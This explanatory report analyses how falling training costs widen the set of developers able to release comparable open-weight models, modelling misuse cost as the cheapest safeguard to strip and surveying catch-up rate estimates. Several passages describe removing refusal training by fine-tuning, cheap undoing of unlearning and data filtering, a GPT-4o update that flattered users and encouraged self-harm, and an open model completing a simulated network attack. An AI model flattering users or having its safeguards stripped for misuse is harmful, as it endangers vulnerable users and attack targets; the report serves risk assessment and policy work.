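# How falling training costs widen the set of developers able to release comparable open models

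## Why one unsafeguarded release matters, and what counts as comparable

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers that turn an input into an output, so anyone with a copy has the working model. DeepSeek's R1, from China, and Meta's Llama 4 are both open-weight. The company behind a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users only send requests. Open-weight models usually aren't fully open source, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes real benefits of open-weight models, which let users keep sensitive data on their own machines and let a team with little money adapt a system that was expensive for someone else to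 train.

Releasing a model's weights also takes away most of the developer's means of stopping misuse. The owner of a closed model can filter requests and answers, ban a user, or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to its GPT-4o model after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which people download more than 3 million times a month and OpenAI cannot recall. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but users can leave it out because it is separate software, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves.

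### Protection inside the weights

Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. This refusal behavior is built into the weights, but users can easily remove it by fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training on examples they choose. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models in circulation were fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards.

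A tamper-resistant safeguard is a protection built into the model itself, meant to survive further training by someone who holds the weights. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning onerous. Researchers therefore measure tamper resistance by the number of training steps or dollars needed to undo the safeguard.

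Developers can raise that cost by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or by training a finished model to "unlearn" a subject or resist simulated tampering. Results so far are modest. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. In a 2025 experiment on models of about 7 billion parameters, data filtering held for up to 10,000 steps, but *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 10,000 steps cost roughly $200. The essay identifies no published measurement of how the cost grows with model size, so the figure for a frontier system could be far higher.

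Even if someone invented a safeguard that cost millions of dollars to remove, how much misuse it prevented would depend on what other models people could download.

### The least protected model sets the price

A person whom one model refuses is likely to try a few others. FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, draws the general conclusion that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on its weakest capable models. For downloadable models it is possible to write this down as a minimum. Call a model comparable if it reaches the capability level at which misuse is the concern, whoever made it. Let r₁, r₂, …, rₙ be the costs of stripping the safeguards from the n comparable open-weight models in existence, and let T be the cost of training a comparable model from nothing. A misuser who wants the ability, and does not care where it comes from, has to pay

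min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, T).

Suppose four developers have safeguards that cost $1 million each to remove, and a fifth relies on refusal training that costs $10 to remove. Misuse then costs $10, and it would still cost $10 if the other four doubled the cost of removing their safeguards to $2 million.

*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that nobody would spend more on removing a safeguard than on training the same model from scratch, which is why the formula includes the training cost, T. T falls every year. A lone attacker with a few thousand dollars may wait a long time to afford it, but an organization with $10 million can afford it much sooner. If that organization publishes its model without a safeguard, it adds a new r, close to zero, to everybody's list. The risk therefore depends mainly on the budget of the outside organization most willing to publish, rather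 than on the misuser's own.

Something like this has already happened, at a lower level of danger. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's frontier closed models, and that two open-weight models already online, from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well. Even if OpenAI's safeguards had been perfect, someone seeking that knowledge would have lost little by downloading one of the other two models instead.

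The minimum overstates how much one unsafeguarded release matters in some respects, because many people who would misuse a model don't look for alternatives. Bengio and colleagues note that when hosting sites take a model down, motivated actors still find copies, but many casual ones give up. A good safeguard on the most popular model presumably discourages some of these casual users too. The minimum also applies separately at each level of capability. If the coalition's best model is stronger than any model available without a safeguard, its safeguard still helps prevent misuse of the extra capability.

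Policymakers often judge an open release by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to what existing models already pose. By that test, the first unsafeguarded model at a given capability level matters a great deal and the tenth hardly at all. But the test also lets each developer excuse a release that goes only slightly beyond the previous one, and Bengio and colleagues warn that these small increments can add up to a substantial total. An estimator therefore needs to choose one capability level and keep it fixed, or the increments will go unnoticed.

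The coalition is the group of developers who put tamper-resistant safeguards on every comparable open-weight model they release. An outside developer is an organization outside the coalition that is able to train a comparable model. The coverage period is the time from the first comparable open-weight release to the first one without the safeguards. It is zero if the first comparable release comes from an outside developer without safeguards. Even if nineteen of twenty developers are in the coalition, the coverage period ends when the twentieth releases a comparable model without safeguards.

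### Falling costs and their two effects

How soon an outside developer turns up depends first on what a comparable model costs to train. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-4, in 2023, was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ of them. The cost is then a simple product:

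cost of training = compute needed × price per unit of compute.

At an illustrative price of one dollar per 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, training a model that needs 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP costs $100 million. This covers only the final training run, which produces the released model, and leaves out the experiments before it.

Training cost is the amount of compute needed times the price per unit of compute, and both fall over time. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach an already achieved capability, and the catch-up rate, a, is the factor by which that compute falls each year. Chip price-performance, the computing power that one dollar spent on AI chips buys, rises by a factor h each year, which lowers the price per unit. If a capability costs C₀ to reach today, it will cost C₀ / (a × h)ᵗ after t years. Because the two rates multiply, moderate improvements in both make the cost fall steeply.

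*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) introduced the framework that most discussions of falling training costs now use. It describes training as two conversions. Hardware converts an investment of i dollars into a compute budget b, so b = f_h(i), and algorithms convert that budget into performance p, so p = f_a(b). Together these give p = f_a(f_h(i)), the performance obtainable from a given investment, a relation the paper calls compute efficiency. Both functions improve over time, so the same investment yields more performance each year.

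Pilz and colleagues' main example comes from image recognition. Training a program to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall in four years, or roughly 3.8-fold a year. The separate trends they cite give a similar figure. Chip price-performance doubled about every two years, a factor of 4 over the period, and the compute needed for 93% accuracy halved every nine months, a factor of about 40. Together these imply a 160-fold fall, close enough to the observed one to suggest that the two trends explain most of it. Image classifiers are small and cheap to train, however, and costs for large language models may not fall at the same rate. The one language model Pilz and colleagues mention is GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the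 company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

In this framework, falling training costs have two effects. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given capability. The performance effect is that each actor can reach a higher capability with the same budget.

Suppose that 3 organizations in the world can spend $100 million or more on a training run, 12 can spend $10 million or more, and 50 can spend $1 million or more. The most any of them can spend is $100 million, and a dangerous ability, X, costs $100 million to reach. Then the compute needed for X falls fivefold, to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the compute a dollar buys doubles, to 10¹⁸ FLOP. The cost of X drops to $10 million. Later it drops tenfold again, to $1 million.

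| | At the start | After one tenfold fall | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching X | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Organizations able to reach X | 3 | 12 | 50 |
| What the leader's $100 million is worth at starting costs | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |

The second row is the access effect and the third is the performance effect. After one tenfold fall, nine more organizations can build X. Meanwhile, the leader has moved on to a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start, and an organization with $10 million is as far behind the leader in spending power as before. How long this takes depends on the two rates. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* takes rates of 3 and 1.4 from the research group Epoch AI, and at those rates a tenfold fall takes about 19 months.

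The example uses the same simplifications as the original. Pilz and colleagues initially assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that each actor has only the models it trains itself. They later relax all three assumptions, and the last matters most for misuse. In their main illustration, a large company reaches "Capability X" first, followed by a mid-sized company and then an individual. With open weights, the individual does not have to wait until they can afford to train such a model, only until the access effect reaches one organization that is willing to publish its weights.

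This is also why the coverage period differs from the "critical period" in Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the same work for policymakers. The critical period runs from a leading developer's discovery of a capability until many groups with fewer resources can reproduce it. The coverage period starts later, with an open-weight release, and a single unsafeguarded model is enough to end it.

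### A fixed level or a moving one

Any estimate depends on which models count as comparable. Comparable models can be defined by a fixed capability, such as giving useful help with a serious cyberattack, or by distance from the frontier, such as "any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run".

In the invented example, two successive tenfold falls in cost raise the number of organizations able to reach the fixed level X from 3 to 12 to 50. For the relative level, the number able to spend at least a tenth of what the leader spends stays at 12, because falling costs help the leader as much as everyone else. If the leader's budget grows faster than the rest, as the budgets of leading companies have, that number may shrink.

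Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found the same split when they forecast how many real models would exceed the compute thresholds that governments had begun to write into law, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. They projected the total compute available for AI, divided it among training runs of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, and counted the models above each threshold. The table gives their median forecasts; the middle column comes from subtracting each year's running total from the next.

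| Year | New models above 10²⁵ FLOP | New models within tenfold of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 15 |

The running total of models above the fixed line of 10²⁵ FLOP is forecast to reach 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306. The interval for the relative level is also wide, at 7 to 35 new models in 2028, but that forecast shows almost no upward trend. These counts include closed models, and one developer may account for several models, so they do not translate directly into numbers of outside developers. They probably also understate growth at a fixed capability, because better methods will let models below the compute line do what previously only models above it could.

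Kumar and Manning leave open which kind of threshold is better, since it depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier. For misuse, the risk seems fairly clearly to depend on whether the attacker's model is good enough for the job, since a company's network doesn't become harder to break into just because a better model exists elsewhere.

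A test from July 2026 shows how much the two readings can differ. UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models, jointly examined Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had announced for open-weight release that month. One of their tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and the institutes judged it to be significantly below the frontier. However, it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. By a relative level, the model would count as still safely behind, but if the level were fixed at "can complete this attack unaided", an open-weight developer had just reached it, at least some of the time.

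"Some of the time" needs to be more precise, because whether Kimi K3 reaches a fixed level depends on the success rate required. It passes if one success in ten attempts is enough, but not if it must succeed more often than not. The best closed models finished the same attack in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a run of the same maximum length cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, so ten attempts at that price would cost less than $500. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and a real intruder who fails nine times may not get a tenth try. A usable definition should state the task, the success rate and how much the misuser may spend on running the model.

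The targets of an attack also change. Firms patch their software, and defenders can use the leaders' stronger models to do it, so an attack that works in 2026 might fail in 2029. Stronger models are much less likely to help defenders in biology. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable protein model may not readily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a weaker one. Demonstrable changes in defences are a reason to revisit a fixed level, but they do not justify tying it to the frontier, which moves whether or not defences have improved.

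### What a general score leaves out

Ideally, researchers would track how the cost of the dangerous ability itself falls, but that takes years of data on many models, and the direct tests are few and recent, and many are secret. Researchers therefore tend to use general measures instead. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for a model's general capability. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on harder tests. Such an index is possible because scores on different tests correlate strongly, even across subjects that seem to have little in common, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* explains.

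An estimator can rely on that correlation. If a model that passes the test for the dangerous ability has a certain ECI, it is reasonable to suspect that later models with the same score also have the ability, and to use the falling cost of reaching that score as a first guess at the falling cost of the ability.

It is only a first guess, because the correlation is loose for specific abilities. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, but its cyber capability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, but level with Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 therefore matches closed models from three different months, depending on what is measured. UK AISI adds that its cyber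 results can't be used to infer other capabilities.

Specialised models are a bigger gap. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI yet be very capable in its field. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general models, but mention biological design tools like AlphaFold as a possible exception. An estimate based on the cost of a general model would greatly underestimate how many developers could build such tools.

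The index can also overstate how dangerous a model is. A developer who filters biology out of the training data might produce a model with a high general score and little dangerous knowledge. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, the index overrates open-weight models, the ones of interest here.

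Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a measurable quantity such as prediction error, from capability, the problems a model can actually solve. Performance improves smoothly with compute, but a capability may appear suddenly, so a model that scores a few points below one that passed could be nearly as dangerous or not dangerous at all. It therefore makes sense to use the index for the trend and a direct test for the starting point, and to treat the required score as a range. For cyberattacks, Epoch AI now also publishes a Cyber ECI, which includes security tests that the general index leaves out.

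Once the level is fixed, the estimator works out how much compute it takes to reach, how fast that amount is falling, and whether newcomers get the same savings as the leaders. The price of that compute, plus other costs such as experiments and staff, determines how many organizations could afford to reach the level. The estimator then uses the record of past releases to estimate how many of those organizations would publish their weights, and from that calculates how long a given coalition's coverage period is likely to last.

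## Measuring how fast the compute for a fixed capability falls

The earlier estimate that a tenfold fall in cost takes about 19 months assumed a catch-up rate of 3, which means the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of three each year. That rate matches a study whose data end in 2023, but most estimates from newer models are higher. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, gives the range of published estimates as 3 to 60 times a year. Over three years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 27 at the low end of that range and 216,000 at the high end.

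### Catching up versus moving the frontier

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean two different things. One is catch-up, which is how much less compute another developer needs to match a capability a year after somebody first reaches it. The other is progress at the frontier, which is the improvement in the strongest models that comes from better methods rather than extra compute. Aaron Scher draws this distinction in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI.

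Frontier progress is hard to measure because knowing how far methods have improved since 2012 would require knowing how well a 2012 method would perform with today's compute, which nobody has tested. Measuring catch-up is easier because it requires only a release date, a test score and an estimate of training compute for each model.

For the coverage period, catch-up is the relevant quantity. An outside developer only has to reach a level that another developer reached earlier, and it has advantages the first developer lacked. It knows the level is reachable, it can read published methods, and it can learn directly from the earlier model, usually through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Anson Ho gives an early example in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI: DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities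 of the language model BERT with about 3% of BERT's training compute.

Compute figures for a distilled model normally leave out the compute used to train its larger teacher model. This omission distorts measurements of frontier progress, but it is appropriate for estimating how fast outside developers can catch up, because they can download an open-weight model and use it as a teacher for free. However, if a coalition model never learned a dangerous subject, its outputs can't teach that subject, and an outside developer has to find the knowledge elsewhere. A catch-up rate for general capability may then overstate how fast developers can catch up on that subject.

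### Fitting a line through the cheapest models

The most direct way to measure catch-up is to follow the least compute anyone has used to reach a given score.

1. List models for which there is a release date, an estimate of training compute and a score on some common index.
2. Choose a score, say 30, and keep only the models that reach it.
3. Go through these in order of release. Keep the first, and after that keep only models that used less compute than every earlier one.
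4. Plot the logarithm of their compute against the date and fit a straight line. If the line falls by s powers of ten a year, the catch-up rate is a = 10ˢ.
5. Repeat this for other scores and combine the slopes.

Scher measured this decline using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The models date from March 2023 to September 2025. Thirty-one models qualified at a score of 30, and five of them set a new low for compute. The line through those five falls by 1.22 powers of ten a year, which gives a catch-up rate of about 17 times a year. The rates at other scores were very different.

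| Score reached | Models that reach it | Models that set a new low | Period they span | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× |
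| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan – Sep 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb – Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 6× |

The median of these slopes is 16× a year. Scher also calculated a weighted mean of 57×, rounded to 60 in the post's title. The weights were subjective, with zero weight for the three highest scores, where two models a few weeks apart determine the line. The compute needed halves every 2.9 months at 16× a year and every two months at 57×.

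The weighted mean depends heavily on the row for a score of 45. Without it, the same weights give about 25× instead of 57×. The median barely changes, so it is the better summary. When Scher repeated the exercise with every available compute estimate, including the doubtful ones, the slope at a score of 50 was about 26 quadrillion times a year, which is obviously unrealistic.

Such numbers arise when the first model to reach a given level is an inefficient one. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute by Scher's figures. The tenfold gap reflects a difference in efficiency between the two companies, not a week of progress in AI training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pair. GPT-5 came out about a month after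 xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating a fivefold saving in a month to a full year gives an implausible reduction by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

A commenter on Scher's post argued that the whole result came from two such models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without either model, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Even without Grok 3, the line at 45 fell more than 3,000-fold a year. The commenter accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but pointed out that such a large change from dropping two data points was a bad sign.

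The critic's other suggestion seems more useful for estimating a coverage period. Developers may catch up more slowly with efficient models than with wasteful ones like Grok 3, in which case a combined rate describes neither group. An estimate therefore has to use a rate that fits its starting point. If that is the compute used by an efficient model, such as one of DeepSeek's, the easy savings have already been made, and a rate inflated by wasteful first models will make outside developers seem closer to catching up than they are.

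Missing models cause a related problem. GPT-4, which scores 21.5, appears in the data as the first model to reach 5, 10, 15 and 20. Weaker models had surely reached some of those scores earlier (GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 8.3), but they have no published compute figures. Those four lines therefore start from a much larger model than the scores required, and are probably too steep. Errors in the compute estimates also push the result up, because the method selects the model with the lowest estimated compute. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year before Scher found that a couple of the compute figures were wrong.

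Comparing two Alibaba models avoids several of these problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scores higher. Scher calculates that the older model took 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the newer one 7.8 × 10²³, an elevenfold drop. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 47-fold in a year. Because both models come from the same company, differences in skill between companies can't explain the gap. But this is only one pair, and Scher picked it partly because both models were near the frontier of efficiency.

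### Fitting an equation to compute and date

The other method uses all the models at once. The researcher fits an equation that relates capability to compute and date, then calculates the catch-up rate from the fitted values.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well each model predicts the next word in standard collections of text, mostly from Wikipedia. The prediction error, L, falls as a model gets more parameters, N, and more training text, D:

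L = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ.

A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The estimate rests on the assumption that better methods make each parameter and each word of text count for more every year, so that a model behaves as if N and D were larger than they are. If effective N grows at a rate n and effective D at a rate d, then effective compute, which is proportional to N × D, grows at n + d, and the catch-up rate is eⁿ⁺ᵈ.

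After trying about 90 versions of its equation, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A halving time of T months means the required compute falls by a factor of a = 2^(12/T) each year, so the central estimate is 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. The familiar "3× a year" comes from this estimate, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives the study's range, rounded to 2 to 6× a year.

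The result is best treated as a historical estimate. It covers only pre-training, the long main run in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, the shorter stages that teach the pre-trained model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Its data also end before reasoning models appeared. The original interval may be too narrow as well. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, now gives 1.5× to 64×, based on updated data, around the same central estimate of 3×.

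*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also led by Anson Ho, replaces word prediction with scores on tests. The authors first combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, for each model. (The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach on a different scale.) They then related C to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k is how much capability a given increase in compute buys, and b is everything else: the quality of the algorithms and the data. To find k, they looked at families of models that differ in size but share the same training recipe. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model and see how fast it rises. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with less compute, by a factor of

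a = e^(Δb / k).

With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6×, a year. That figure is for the models with the highest capability at each date. For the models with the highest b, meaning those that got the most from their compute, the figure is about 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×. The second figure is closer to what is needed for a coverage estimate, because it tracks the most efficient developers rather than the strongest ones.

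The weak point is k, which comes from only three model families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. These gave values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 respectively, and because k is in the exponent, small differences have large effects. For the most efficient models, the estimate is 4× a year with the LLaMA 2 value and 30× with the LLaMA 3.1 value. Ho, Denain and colleagues were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it.

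Other ways of dividing the credit between compute and better methods gave different rates. Estimating k from all models with a known compute figure lowered the rate for the most efficient models to 3.5×, with a 95% interval of 2.6× to 4.8×. An ordinary regression on compute and date together gave 20×, with an interval of 7× to 40×. The data can't settle how to divide the credit, because newer models are usually also larger, which leaves a regression little basis for separating the two effects.

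As a check, the authors also drew lines through the models that set a new low for compute at each capability level, as Scher later did. The slopes ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of 10×, but the authors considered the method unreliable and put it in an appendix. Scher found this odd because the lines used more models than the twelve behind their main estimate. That objection is fair, but the lines are also weakly supported, since most of the models at each level set no record and so don't affect the slope.

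Another objection, from the economist Parker Whitfill, is that equations of this kind wrongly assume every developer has equally good methods at any given date. If the companies with the best methods also have the most compute, the equation attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better methods, and the estimated catch-up rate is too low. If companies with poor methods compensate by spending more on compute, the estimate is too high. According to Anson Ho, correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower than one of his own papers had estimated, which he calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

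The equations also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains up to 2023 to two innovations that save proportionally more in larger runs.

### Problems with both methods

Both methods assume that test scores reflect real capability. If developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests, later models will seem more capable than they are, and catch-up will seem faster than it is. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report in public with benchmarks they don't. Models looked stronger on the reported benchmarks, as they would if developers trained for them, but only by 0.12 units on the capability scale, or two to three months of progress at the frontier. A difference of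 that size could easily have been chance.

Even a small bias matters when k is small. At k = 0.168, a difference of 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of e^0.71, or about 2, in compute. If the newer model in a comparison had all of this advantage and the older one had none, a measured rate of 9× a year would fall to about 4.5× for models a year apart, or about 6× for models two years apart. The test also averages over all models, so it doesn't show whether the small, cheap models that set the catch-up line are more closely fitted to the tests than large ones. Anson Ho thinks this problem should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, since models do carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

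Post-training is harder to correct for because companies rarely publish how much compute it takes. Most data sets count only pre-training, so any later gains appear to take no compute. These gains can be large. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* (2026) reports that a July 2026 update to DeepSeek's V4 Flash model scored 50 on the Intelligence Index, against 40 for the version released in April. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the model further, so a table of pre-training compute would list the same figure for both versions. Scher guesses that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the great majority of models up to 2025, with Grok 4 as an exception. If so, leaving out post-training hardly changes the older estimates, but the error grows as developers put more of their compute into it.

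An outside developer benefits from better post-training, so a catch-up rate should include it. But the figures may understate the compute required, because the usual table counts only pre-training. A developer that uses as much compute for post-training as for pre-training needs twice the amount shown.

Reasoning models also shift some of the computation from training to use, because they reach higher scores partly by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In the Alibaba comparison, the newer model wrote about 60 million tokens (words or fragments of words) to complete the index's tests, and the older one wrote 8.5 million. A model that is cheaper to train is therefore not necessarily cheaper to use. Scher argues that this matters little for catastrophic misuse, because running a model usually costs little compared with what a serious attacker can spend. The critic replied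 that these costs do matter for the most difficult tasks that models can do today. A coverage estimate accounts for them through the spending limit in its definition of a comparable model.

### What single comparisons suggest

Because of these difficulties, it helps to look at a few cases that need little statistics. Anson Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. They took about the same amount of compute to train, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho uses the way MMLU scores rise with compute among OpenAI's other models to work out how much more compute an older method would have needed to do as well. The result implies that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, or 32 to about 3,000 over five years.

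*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay that questions the fast estimates, makes a comparison over an even longer period. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, the researcher Andrej Karpathy matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with nanochat, a small model that costs $73 to train. The cost therefore fell 600-fold, or about 2.5× a year, though some of the fall came from cheaper chips rather than from needing less compute.

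These cases give slower rates than most of the recent statistical estimates. They cover longer periods, so catch-up may have sped up since about 2023, when distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training became common. The recent estimates may also be too high. Both explanations are probably partly true. Anson Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and that at 10× a year the second would be a million times more efficient than the first. Their architectures don't differ nearly enough to explain that. He thinks much of the improvement came from better data, but isn't sure that even this would account for a millionfold gain.

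He estimates that, overall, the compute needed falls by about 10× a year, counting post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. He adds that his answer might change from day to day. Scher's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central figure | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3× | 2× to 6×, later widened to 1.5× to 64× |
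| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most efficient models | Benchmark scores, 2023–2025 | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| The same authors, lines through the cheapest models | Benchmark scores, 2023–2025 | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher, median | Intelligence Index, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2× to 30,000× across scores |
| Scher, weighted mean | Intelligence Index, 2023–2025 | 57× | mostly 10× to 100× with other data choices |
| GPT-3 against gpt-oss-20b | One pair, 2020–2025 | – | 2× to 5× |
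| Anson Ho's judgment | All of the above | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) |

No estimate since then has narrowed the range much. In October 2026, Tadepalli pooled four earlier estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and got about 2.5× a year. Tadepalli gave most weight to the falling compute needed to run a model, because the paper is about how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. Tadepalli also found that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

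### A forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index, which no model trained with less compute had matched. Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Starting from this model, Scher's post gives a prediction of the least training compute a model would need to score 65 a year later, and the critic replied with their own prediction in the discussion below the post.

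Scher predicted 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. Scher's prediction implied a catch-up rate of 20×, and the critic's about 13×, with a range of roughly 4× to 63×. Although they disagreed about method, their predictions were less than a factor of two apart, and Scher remarked on the similarity. The critic added that this way of measuring would probably exaggerate the true rate, partly because later models are more likely to have trained for the tests.

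The forecast's deadline has passed, but the index can't show whether it was right, because a score of 65 no longer means the same thing. Version 4.0 dropped three of the old benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, as VentureBeat reported. The best models scored 50 on it, compared with 73 on the previous version, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three more tests, removed one and changed the weights. In August the top model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63 by Artificial Analysis' count, so no model then reached 65. The firm introduced version 4.2 in early September, weeks before the deadline, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now describes version 5.0.1, with nine tests.

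DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp shows how far the scale has moved. In spring 2026, a directory of AI models on the website Design for Online listed it at 32.9, half its original score, though the model hadn't changed. The directory copies its figures from Artificial Analysis.

Some evidence suggests that small models have since overtaken it. In August 2026 Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52, one point behind open-weight models of 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. The comparison with 32.9 is rough because the version changed between spring and August, but the gap is wide. However, a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens of training text. If Qwen 3.8 27B uses all its parameters for every token and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, as Qwen2.5-72B was, it took about 2.9 × 10²⁴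 FLOP, only a quarter less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. To meet the critic's forecast, it would have had to be trained on fewer than 2 trillion tokens.

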